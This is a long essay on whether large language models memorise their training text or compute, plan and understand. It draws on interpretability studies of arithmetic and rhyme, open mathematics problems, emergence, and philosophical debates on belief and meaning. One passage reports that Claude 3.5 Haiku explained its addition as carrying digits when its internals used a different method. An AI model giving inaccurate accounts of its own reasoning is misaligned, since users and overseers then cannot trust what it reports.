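Othello-GPT could not have memorised its games, because there are too many possible games and the test games were new. Memorisation is harder to rule out in a large language model, because it learns to predict the next token from trillions of tokens of text, and someone has already written down the answers to most of the questions people ask it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, suggest assuming at first that such a model is an ordinary version of Block's machine, then looking for evidence against that assumption.

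Those who seriously claim that a language model is a lookup table mean that it stores its training text in compressed form, finds the passages most like the prompt, and returns them with small changes. Nobody thinks it stores a reply to every possible conversation. The claim matters because a system that only retrieved and altered passages would have no understanding of the text that it could apply to new cases.

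### How many bits fit in a weight

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store by training small models on sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Random sequences have no grammar or subject matter, so a model can only predict them by memorising them.

A random token from this vocabulary carries log₂ 2,048, or 11 bits. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2, someone who has the model needs only 1 more bit to identify the token, so the model has supplied the other 10. For *N* sequences of 704 bits each, the total is

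memorised bits = 704*N* − Σ log₂(1/*p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each correct token and the sum runs over all the tokens. As Morris and colleagues added more sequences, this total rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million weights stopped at about 25 million bits, which is as much as 36,000 of the sequences contain. Across all the models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the number of digits used to store each weight raised it only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra digits held no memories.

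Other experiments give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight, and the lower figure comes from models that memorised invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per weight in a similar experiment with random labels. Training may not store information in the most efficient way, so these figures are lower bounds on what the weights could hold.

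The conclusion about training text holds despite this uncertainty. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, which is about one two-thousandth of the text. Even if the text were compressed to a tenth of its size, the model could store only about half a per cent of it. If the model's entire 32-gigabyte file held uncompressed training text, it would still hold less than 1 per cent of the total.

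The number of possible prompts makes the mismatch far greater. There are about 10^4,699 prompts of 1,000 tokens. Even if only one in 10^4,000 made sense, about 10^699 would remain, while the model can store only about 3 × 10^10 bits.

A language model therefore can't be a complete table of its training text, let alone of its possible prompts. Training compresses the text and loses information, as a computer does when it shrinks a photograph. A model that has to discard almost everything does best by keeping what helps to predict many texts at once, such as spelling, grammar and often-repeated facts. Calling this compression doesn't tell us what form the surviving information takes or how the model uses it.

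### Reciting the training text

A model can memorise particular passages despite the limit on its total storage. A novel of 600,000 characters contains about 900,000 bits at Shannon's rate of 1.5 bits per letter, so 3.6 gigabytes would hold about 30,000 such novels if the model stored nothing else.

In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported that Llama 3.1 70B, a freely available model from Meta, had memorised *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. Even the largest models they tested had not memorised most books. The internet contains many copies of a famous book and many quotations from it, and each repetition gives a model another chance to learn the text.

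Morris and colleagues examined the opposite case by training models on web text with all duplicates removed. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether it continued word for word. Models trained on very small sets completed every passage in them. The success rate fell as the training set grew, but it levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate at which the models completed passages they had never seen. The models were predicting these passages, much as a person can finish some sentences in a contract they have never read. A model's ability to recite a text is therefore weaker evidence that it has stored the text than it seems.

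Producing new text is equally weak evidence of understanding. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that language models produce text that is not in their training data, and conclude that the models are not literally Block's machine. But the two-line grammar about cats and rats also produces sentences that nobody has written before. Millière and Buckner also describe a more sophisticated sceptic, who holds that models succeed on cases similar to their training examples but fail on different ones. To answer this sceptic, we have to look at how a model gets its answers and how well it does on problems unlike any it has seen.

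### Adding without carrying

Small sums are a good test of whether a model stores answers or computes them, because a table of all the answers would fit in the model. Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, has a single token for every number up to 1,000. About 500,000 additions have an answer in that range. Each answer takes 10 bits, so the full table would use less than a five-thousandth of the model's storage capacity.

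Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, tested whether four language models used such a table, the method children learn at school, or something else. They gave the models problems such as "226 − 68 =", replaced the activity of one component with its activity on a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, about 200 units in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the layer's units, were enough to answer correctly.

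The researchers could match 91 per cent of these units to a simple rule. One unit becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes the numbers in that range more probable. Another kind responds when the first number is even. The units' effects add up to produce the answer, which no single rule determines. Suppose a second unit raises the probability of numbers between 140 and 160, and a third raises the probability of numbers ending in 8. The only number that all three make more probable is 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68.

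To check that the model relied on these rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the units that followed a particular rule. Accuracy on the problems that rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and accuracy on other problems fell by less. The model kept some of its accuracy because several rules apply to each problem. When it got a problem wrong, the rules that applied gave too little combined support to the right answer, even though there were slightly more of them than for the problems it solved.

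Nikankin and colleagues called this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and placed it between memorisation and a general algorithm. It resembles the rules for particular squares in Othello-GPT, and like them it doesn't guarantee a correct result, as an adder's exact rule does. The finding may not apply to every model, because the school method needs separate digits and these four models represent a number such as 226 as one token.

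Another group of researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They used a second network to break the model's activity down into features, patterns that respond to something recognisable, and found two parallel paths. One path makes a rough estimate, in which a number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a sum near 92. The other path handles only the last digits, and one of its features encodes that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

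The last-digit path works like a lookup table. It needs 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, and most people have memorised the same ones. Combined with the rough estimates, those entries are enough to add any of the 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Haiku retrieves part of an answer and works out the rest, whereas Block's machine retrieves a finished answer. The adder's rule for a single column could also be stored as a table with eight rows, but the adder would still be computing its sums rather than looking them up.

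Haiku also uses its addition table when the text doesn't explicitly ask for a sum. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active when the model was about to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. The feature was also active in a column of astronomical measurements, where an observation that began at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes was due to end at minute 45. For a table of memorised sums to be used this widely, other parts of the model must be able to detect when addition is needed.

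When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but they had found no sign of this method in its activity. The model had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had separately learned to add. Its description is therefore poor evidence of how it adds, even though it would be a correct answer to a question about arithmetic.

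Researchers still disagree about the details. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. Height along the helix can record a number's size, and position around it can record a remainder. On a circle divided into ten, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding these angles gives 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining positions in this way, and they call the method the "Clock" algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues regard features like these as one part of a larger mixture. On both accounts, the models work with the size of a number and its remainder, and don't look up whole sums.

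### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model produces one token at a time. The researchers who traced Haiku's addition used rhyming couplets to test whether the model looks further ahead than the next word. After a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. If Haiku were improvising, it would select a rhyme only when it reached the last word. The "rabbit" feature also affected words in the middle of the line by promoting a comparison that a rabbit could complete.

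The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, and the model reworded the line to end in "habit" instead. In another test, they inserted either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned ending in 25 poems, and the new line ended with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, when one poem's first line ended in "fall" and they inserted "green", the model wrote "And all the world is wet and green." The same change had no such effect at other points in the line.

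Retrieval explains these results poorly. A line that ends in "green" doesn't rhyme with "fall", so the model is unlikely to have copied the pair from a poem. It had to find words that fitted the first line and led naturally to an ending it had not chosen. Haiku still relied on stored knowledge, such as which words rhyme with "grab it" and what people usually say about rabbits, but it used that knowledge to write a line that led to a word it had not yet written.

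The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or their method misses some of its plans. The plans also cover only one line of verse, but they pass the same test as Othello-GPT's board, because editing them changes the output as predicted.

### New combinations of old parts

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni devised a test of systematicity, the property that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks could not explain. They trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The networks saw "jump" only by itself, while other verbs appeared in many combinations. A person who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean can work out "jump twice", but these networks almost always failed.

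Later tests separated two versions of this skill. In one, a known word appears in a new place, as "jump" does in "jump twice". In the other, the structure itself is new, for example with more phrases nested inside one another than in any training example. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, were almost perfect on the first kind of test but failed almost completely on the second. Some of this failure came from accidental patterns in the test material, such as a phrase that always appeared in the same position during training. When researchers removed these patterns from the training examples without changing what the examples meant, the networks did much better.

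In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of invented languages with small vocabularies. For example, if "dax" means a red circle, "lug" means a blue circle and "lug fep" means three blue circles, then "dax fep" should mean three red circles. The meanings changed from one language to the next, so memorising them did not help, and the network had to learn to work them out from a few examples. It became as accurate as people on new languages and made some of the same mistakes.

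Critics replied that Lake and Baroni's model had learned a sophisticated form of pattern matching. According to Millière and Buckner, these critics found that it failed on trivial variations, that its answers changed when words were arbitrarily paired with different meanings, and that it couldn't handle more repetitions than it had seen in training. People also have such limits, though a grammar in Chomsky's sense does not. Whether Lake and Baroni answered Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore depends on whether the goal is to explain an ideal speaker or an actual one.

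Researchers have found transformers that learned to use part of their internal activity as a kind of addressable memory, which lets them track which value belongs to which variable. Others have found that language models link a thing to its properties by adding a shared marker to both. A marker that works for any pair is a reusable part of the sort Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. According to Millière and Buckner, it is still debatable whether such a network has a language of thought or achieves the same results in a different way.

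Nearly all of these tests use artificial languages and small networks, because researchers need to know exactly what the training data contained. Nobody can check all the data a commercial model was trained on, so its success on a familiar type of sentence is weak evidence of how it generalises.

### Problems with no published answer

Unsolved mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because nobody has written down an answer for a model to memorise. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in artificial intelligence, used 68 of them in a test described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). They come from the hundreds of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these questions, selected the 68 he thought most interesting and difficult. All were unsolved in August 2026.

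Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets. It solved three more problems, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Astra made two to five attempts at each of 56 of the remaining 63 problems and solved none of them.

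| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| How small can a set's largest number be if all its subsets have different sums? | Conjecture disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Can a nearly two-colourable network need infinitely many colours? | Conjecture disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| How many primes divide the sums of pairs from a set? | Conjecture proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
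| Does a network with enough lines contain every tree of a given size? | Conjecture proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Which growth rates can a limit on the number of lines have? | Conjecture proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

A model can fail this test even if it has the mathematical idea. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier proof by an OpenAI model that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the proof relied on.

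The five solutions were not retrieved, because no answers existed beforehand. The repeated successes also suggest that Astra was not retrieving proofs, since a model that had memorised a proof would be more likely to give the same one each time. Astra proved the statement about primes four times, and Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that these proofs include three distinct arguments. For a set of *n* numbers, the arguments showed that the number of primes grows at least as fast as *n*^(1/8), *n*^(1/3) and *n*^(1/2) respectively.

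A model can still solve an open problem with methods it has read about. Astra's proof about trees is a clear example. A tree here is a connected network of dots and lines without any loops. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured in 1962 that any network of *n* dots with more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 lines contains every tree of *k* dots. Let *m* be the number of lines. The proof counts the ways to put all the dots in a row and then choose a dot that has a line to the first one. There are exactly 2*m*(*n* − 1)! ways. If some tree of *k* dots is missing from the network, a further argument shows that there are at most (*k* − 2)*n*! ways. Together these give

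2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*!, and so *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2.

A network with more lines than this must therefore contain the tree. Mathematics students learn the general method, which is to count the same thing in two ways, but for over sixty years nobody had found the right thing to count. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change in existing methods, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. Astra could also search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, none later than 2022. Its contribution was to find a combination of known methods that worked.

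The scores were soon out of date. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published more than 700 papers by an unreleased model. By 29 October, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's web page tracking the same problems, listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in those papers. The count includes solutions from anyone, with or without artificial intelligence.

The October release is weaker evidence about how often such a model succeeds. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and claimed to have solved 372, but published no data on which ones the model failed to solve. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed full solutions for only 63 per cent of the 372 and special cases for another 27 per cent. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs. Counts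 of the solutions with a complete machine-checked proof range from 127, about a third, to Leech and colleagues' figure of 42 per cent. Nobody had yet confirmed that the machine-readable statements matched the original problems.

Mathematicians soon recognised some of the methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a trick he had used in several papers, which replaces one kind of geometrical object with another from a distant branch of mathematics. He found the trick, along with two papers that had used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he said "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. The model retrieved the trick in some sense, but it also had to determine that the trick applied to two problems where Sauer had not used it.

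Unpublished work makes retrieval harder to rule out. After OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, an academic suggested that the model may have drawn on his unpublished work. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI denies this. An open problem has no published answer, but people may have already solved most of it in drafts, talks or messages.

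### Sudden abilities and the choice of score

Some people see a difference in kind in how such abilities appear as models grow. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. One of their examples was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Small versions of GPT-3 got almost every problem wrong, and performance rose sharply at 13 billion weights. If this pattern is real, it is the sharp threshold that one reading of "qualitatively different" requires.

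Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent. If only a perfect answer earns credit, the model succeeds with probability *p*^10.

| Each token correct | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
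| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

A steady improvement in the first column produces a long flat stretch and then a steep climb in the second. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly right answers, most of the suddenness disappeared. They also produced apparent jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

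This explains the shape of the curves, but the abilities are still real. Someone who needs a correct total can't use one with a wrong digit, so a model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time is far more useful than one that succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time. The reply does undermine the inference that a sudden rise in a score reflects a sudden change inside the model. Nikankin and colleagues found no such change when they examined versions of one model saved during training. Its arithmetic rules built up gradually, and it relied on the same kind of mechanism from the earliest version they tested, which could already do arithmetic well.

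Morris and colleagues found that their models memorised individual passages until the training text contained more information than the models could store. The models began to rely on patterns that also helped with new text only after crossing this measurable threshold. The researchers suggest that a model without room for separate passages has to store what the passages share. The threshold depends on the amount of text per weight, so a model that grows while the text stays the same moves back towards memorising. This counts against the idea that size alone produces understanding.

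In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when a few higher-level variables can replace a description of a great many parts, as pressure and temperature do for the molecules of a gas. This definition is close to Anderson's idea that large systems need new kinds of explanation. In 2025 David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued that a surprising jump in a score is not emergence in this sense. They added that intelligence means doing more with less, so a long list of abilities is not enough to establish it.

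By that standard, how a model gets an answer matters more than how suddenly it started getting the answer right. Haiku's table of last digits is a small example of doing more with less, because the same hundred entries help it work out sums, the minutes of an observation and the year of a journal. Llama3-8B's overlapping rules are closer to the opposite, because the model needs thousands of units for calculations that a few hundred logic gates could do without error.

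## Whether scale gives language models beliefs or understanding

Haiku's table of digits and its planned rhymes are very different from Block's machine, which is a lookup table, but they don't show that Haiku believes or understands anything. Millière and Buckner start by assuming that a model works like Block's machine, then look for evidence against this. The method comes from the study of animals, where researchers assume that a clever-looking act is a reflex or a trained habit until experiments rule this out. But ruling out one simple explanation leaves many others. The networks in ACAS Xu, for example, aren't lookup tables either, but that is no reason to credit them with understanding.

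Sceptics can also reject too much if they infer that a model does nothing but predict tokens because it was trained to predict them. Millière and Buckner call this the "redescription fallacy". The same reasoning would imply that eyes don't see, because evolution selected them only for their effect on survival and reproduction. Training explains why a model has certain internal parts, but doesn't describe what those parts do.

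Experiments on grammar show what the method can establish. Models trained only on text in which every verb stood next to its subject still matched verbs to subjects many words away. In another study, researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal states, and its verbs stopped agreeing with their subjects. Millière and Buckner suggest a further test for when a model puts a plural verb after a singular subject. If its internal state encoded the subject as plural, and correcting that state corrects the verb, the model probably made the mistake because it misrepresented the sentence. A state that can be wrong in this way is closer to a belief than one that merely causes outputs. But this state concerns grammar, and a belief about gravity would need a state that represents something outside the text.

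### What good prediction requires

One argument for such states starts from how hard it is to predict text:

1. What people write next often depends on facts about the world, so a predictor that captures those facts makes fewer errors.
2. A model can't store all the text it has to predict, so it does best by storing what many texts have in common, including such facts.
3. Training favours whatever reduces errors.
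4. A model trained on enough text therefore represents the world, and to use such representations in producing apt replies is to understand.

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* gives the example of a physics textbook, whose words are easier to predict with some grasp of physics.

A small case shows why the first three steps are plausible. Someone picks one of two coins at random, tosses it repeatedly and writes down the results. One coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. After *h* heads and *t* tails, Bayes' rule puts the odds that it is the first coin at

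9^(*h* − *t*) to 1.

After two heads the odds are 81 to 1, and the best forecast for a third head is 89 per cent. A predictor that ignored the record would forecast 50 per cent. To forecast as well as possible, a predictor must keep track of *h* − *t* or something equivalent, and it can discard everything else. Across the roughly one million possible sequences of twenty tosses, *h* − *t* takes only 21 values.

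In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues found something similar in transformers they trained on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the networks learned to encode the probability of each hidden state, in the geometrical arrangement that the theory of ideal prediction implies. The networks also encoded information about tokens beyond the next one.

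The argument goes too far in concluding that training produces whatever would help prediction. Training reduces the average error, and a fact that rarely matters hardly affects the average. If missing a fact adds one bit of error on one token in a million, learning it reduces the average error by a millionth of a bit per token. The networks trained on Manhattan taxi routes predicted legal turns almost perfectly without recovering a coherent map. So excellent prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the facts behind its data.

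The last step also goes too far. The coin predictor tracks *h* − *t*, but it would make the same forecasts if the record came from a biased referee, so its forecasts don't determine what that number is about. An efficient predictor for a long list of sums would contain an adder, but an adder doesn't understand anything. Efficient prediction gives a system whatever structure helps predict its data, and we need a further argument to show that this structure amounts to understanding.

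Goldstein and Levinstein make the weaker claim that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict words. This is enough to answer the objection that a system trained on prediction can't represent anything, but experiments are needed to show whether such systems do represent the world. This version of the argument requires training text varied enough that many different facts affect the next word, and it depends little on the number of possible inputs.

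### Fitting without rules

Millière and Buckner's more sophisticated sceptic says that models only interpolate between their training examples. Suppose a program stores the sine of an angle at every tenth of a radian around a circle and draws straight lines between the stored values. With 64 values, it gives the sine of any angle in the circle to within 0.1²/8, or about 0.001, though it contains no rule of trigonometry. It cannot give the sine of an angle beyond the end of its table, whereas someone who knows that the sine repeats after a full turn can work it out.

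In *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020), the neuroscientists Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein argued that brains work more like this program than like a mathematician. A brain has an enormous number of adjustable connections, and daily life gives it a dense sample of the situations it will face. Evolution and learning keep whatever works, whether or not it follows a simple rule. When the sample is dense enough, nearly every new situation falls between familiar ones, and interpolating between them can look like knowing a rule. So if "merely fitting data" ruled out understanding, it would rule out much of human understanding too.

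This is a good reply to anyone who relies on that phrase to separate people from machines, but it doesn't show that a machine that fits data understands anything, since the sine program fits data too. A critic can add that people also extrapolate by explicit rules, as in algebra. Hasson and colleagues thought that deliberate reasoning rests on the same fitted machinery, but the critic may say that this reasoning still distinguishes people from the machines. A language model is also trained on far more words than any child hears.

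The size of the input space makes it harder to state the dispute over whether language models understand or only interpolate. Ten evenly spaced samples may be enough to cover one dimension, but the same spacing in 20 dimensions takes 10^20 samples. Texts of 1,000 tokens vary in many more ways than that, so no training set could cover them densely. To interpolate, a model must first represent texts so that those that call for similar continuations are close together, and finding such a representation is most of the difficulty. Two proofs that use the same trick may share hardly a word. If they count as close, adapting one to produce the other is interpolation, whether a model or a mathematician does it.

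Millière and Buckner define interpolation relative to a suitable measure of similarity. A sceptic who criticises a model for only interpolating has to say which measure to use, because otherwise they could attribute any success to similarity after the fact.

Failures on small variations are better evidence for the sceptic. Millière and Buckner report that models which solve advanced mathematics problems can still fail variations on the trick question about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. The models seem to respond to the familiar wording and miss what has changed. But people make related errors. Like models, they are more likely to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable. Such errors show that a system relies partly on familiar content, but it may still have a general method. Researchers found one general mechanism for solving syllogisms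 in language models that conflicting knowledge stored elsewhere in the model could override.

### Representations without settled beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein examine five conditions that philosophers have proposed for mental representation and conclude that language models meet all of them.

| Condition on internal states | Some of the evidence they cite |
|---|---|
| They carry information about the world | Probes can read the locations of places and the dates of events from Llama-2 |
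| They help to cause outputs | Edits to Othello-GPT's board change its predicted moves |
| They support ordinary patterns of reasoning | GPT-4 weighs an object's purpose and construction much as people do when judging whether it is a mop |
| Their structure mirrors what they represent | GPT-3 can extend a scheme for coding reds to blues |
| A process of selection gave them their function | Training keeps weights that reduce errors |

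The evidence about structure comes from Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who showed GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1, along with words for where the 1 was. After seeing examples only for north and east, the model could also label south and west. To check for memorized pairs, they rotated the grids so that the words no longer had their usual directions, and the model adapted. Its internal relations between directions must therefore have matched the real ones fairly well, though it had learned from text alone.

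Goldstein and Levinstein allow that a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of these conditions, and hold that language models meet them more fully. This makes representation a matter of degree, as in Dennett's series of thermostats. They don't claim that this is enough for belief, because they find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models' representations also combine with desires to guide action.

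Their best evidence for such guidance comes from coding agents, which are language models connected to tools for editing and running software. They break a task into steps, write a plan, test their programs and try something else when a test fails. It is natural to say that an agent believes a file contains an error and wants to fix it, even though its goal comes from a user's instructions, it may remember nothing from earlier sessions, and several stages of training and prompting influence its behaviour in conflicting ways.

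The third difficulty is the most serious. Employees also get their tasks from someone else, and engineers can add a memory to a model. But even an agent with a memory and a free choice of tasks could be a collection of competing tendencies, which may not have any one set of aims for its beliefs to serve.

### The model and the system around it

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argued that predicting a sentence is different from believing it. Given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model predicts only which words are likely to come next in human writing. It does the same when asked where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, although one answer depends on history and the other on a novel. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is not the same as knowing where Burundi is.

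Shanahan distinguished the bare model, which assigns probabilities to tokens, from the chatbot built around it. He thought ascribing beliefs to the bare model was a category mistake, like saying that an encyclopaedia literally knows the facts it contains. He accepted that it makes sense to ask whether a whole chatbot has beliefs, but he denied that a simple one does, because it can't check its words against the world or take part in the ways people settle what is true.

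Shanahan also considered the reply that training might have produced internal mechanisms that deserve to be called beliefs. He answered that no such mechanism can in itself be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. That is too strong if it covers every possible mechanism. True sentences fit together in ways that false ones often don't, so tracking the difference could improve a model's predictions. A model may also have a state that usually matches the facts even if it can't check a particular claim, like a person who learned geography entirely from books. Shanahan's point about checking is more persuasive as a condition for having beliefs in the full sense.

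In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) objected that readers had taken his earlier paper to be reductionist. He had never concluded that language models could not have beliefs. He explained that the paper considers a series of increasingly sophisticated systems, and that talk of belief needs fewer and fewer qualifications as the systems become more sophisticated. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), which he co-wrote, calls today's models "surely more than 'stochastic parrots'", but finds little reason to take a model's claims about its own consciousness at face value.

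He has also suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. In 2023 he and two colleagues illustrated this with a guessing game in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object. If the player asks for the answer, then goes back to the same point and asks again, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. It was playing someone with an object in mind without having chosen one.

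A system moves up Shanahan's series by gaining access to outside information, images or a body, not by becoming larger. His view therefore agrees with the reply that open-ended input from the world matters more than the number of possible inputs. He gives generativity even less weight, since he accepts that the bare model can generate apt text on almost any subject but still places it at the bottom of the series.

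### Words without intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. If they are right, a model's sentences are meaningless no matter how many it produces.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." Suppose Sita says this because she has mistaken a cricket bat in the window for the animal. Everyone around her can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. Most people would still judge that what she said is false, so her intention must help to determine what "bat" means here. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages. The intention needn't be conscious,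 as long as Sita's thought about the animal explains why she said "bat".

Externalists reply that words get their reference from their history, not from what a speaker has in mind. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine Lucy, who has read on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she has no other information about him. A model trained on people's uses of "Peano" might refer to him in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a speaker can borrow a name's reference only by intending to use the name as others do. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who remarked that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would no longer be using it to refer to the emperor.

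Some externalists think that a model's design can substitute for this intention, because training makes the model continue existing patterns of use. That is a reasonable answer for names such as "Peano", but it is less helpful for "bat", because the word has two established meanings and something has to select one.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think nothing in a model could do this, partly because the same vector, or list of numbers, encodes both senses of "bat". This is true only of the starting vector. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that each layer then updates a token's vector using the words before it, so "bat" can have a different internal state in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that this difference is not an intention. But they count an intention as a link from an internal representation to behaviour, so they would have to explain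 why no such state qualifies.

Another reply draws on conceptual-role theories, which hold that a word's meaning lies in its connections with other words and with reasoning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill point out that "justice" has a meaning without naming an object we can point to, and that text is full of evidence about such connections. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that a system may follow the rule for "and", under which "A and B" holds exactly when A and B both hold, but so does a logic gate in an electrical panel. They argue that the rule is about conjunction only if A and B already stand for claims.

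This response treats one word at a time. A whole vocabulary has far more internal structure, and Dennett's thermostat argument gives a reason to think that far fewer interpretations will fit it. But structure alone never narrows the interpretations to one, so the conceptual-role reply must be combined with a theory that connects the words to the world.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine that the people who wrote the training text spoke a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. Training would plausibly produce the same weights and outputs, so they conclude that the outputs aren't sensitive to meaning. An externalist can accept the scenario but reject that conclusion, since what words mean can depend on the speaker's surroundings, as with Putnam's twins, who are alike inside but use "water" to refer to different liquids.

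Some people explain the usefulness of chatbots by saying that readers supply the meaning, as someone might on finding an ant's trail in the shape of a sentence. This explains how a single accidental sentence can seem meaningful, but not why a chatbot's replies stay apt when the reader doesn't know what the answer should be. The chatbot's training on meaningful text might explain that.

Even if a language model's outputs were meaningless, the model might still have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein compare the model to a person who pronounces French sentences without knowing French. Whether that person's words mean anything doesn't settle whether the person has beliefs. The argument that the outputs are meaningless takes models' lack of intentions as a premise, so it can't be used to show that models have no beliefs or intentions.

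### Training by reward

By Butlin's criterion, a system is an agent only if it has learned from what its outputs lead to. Some stages of a language model's training meet this criterion and others don't. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and its predictions don't affect what comes next. This is supervised learning on a vast scale, but by Butlin's criterion no amount of it produces an agent.

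Developers now also train language models with a lot of reinforcement learning. Often, a model writes out a long series of steps towards a solution, and a program checks only the final answer. An early step gets no reward of its own, but it becomes part of the text from which the model continues, so training can favour steps that lead to a reward later. This is the sensitivity to instrumental value that Butlin requires. Millière and Buckner say that many systems built on language models arguably meet this requirement, but that most of them fall short of his standard for desires, because their designers specify their goals and the systems don't develop a coherent set of their own.

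Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which models did better after training on written "reasoning" that was invalid or even nonsensical. The text between a question and its answer can therefore help a model without stating the reasons for the answer.

Butlin's problem about copies also arises here. In 2025 the company DeepSeek trained smaller models to imitate the solutions of R1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning. On Butlin's account, R1 may be an agent while the smaller models are not, even when they solve a problem by the same steps.

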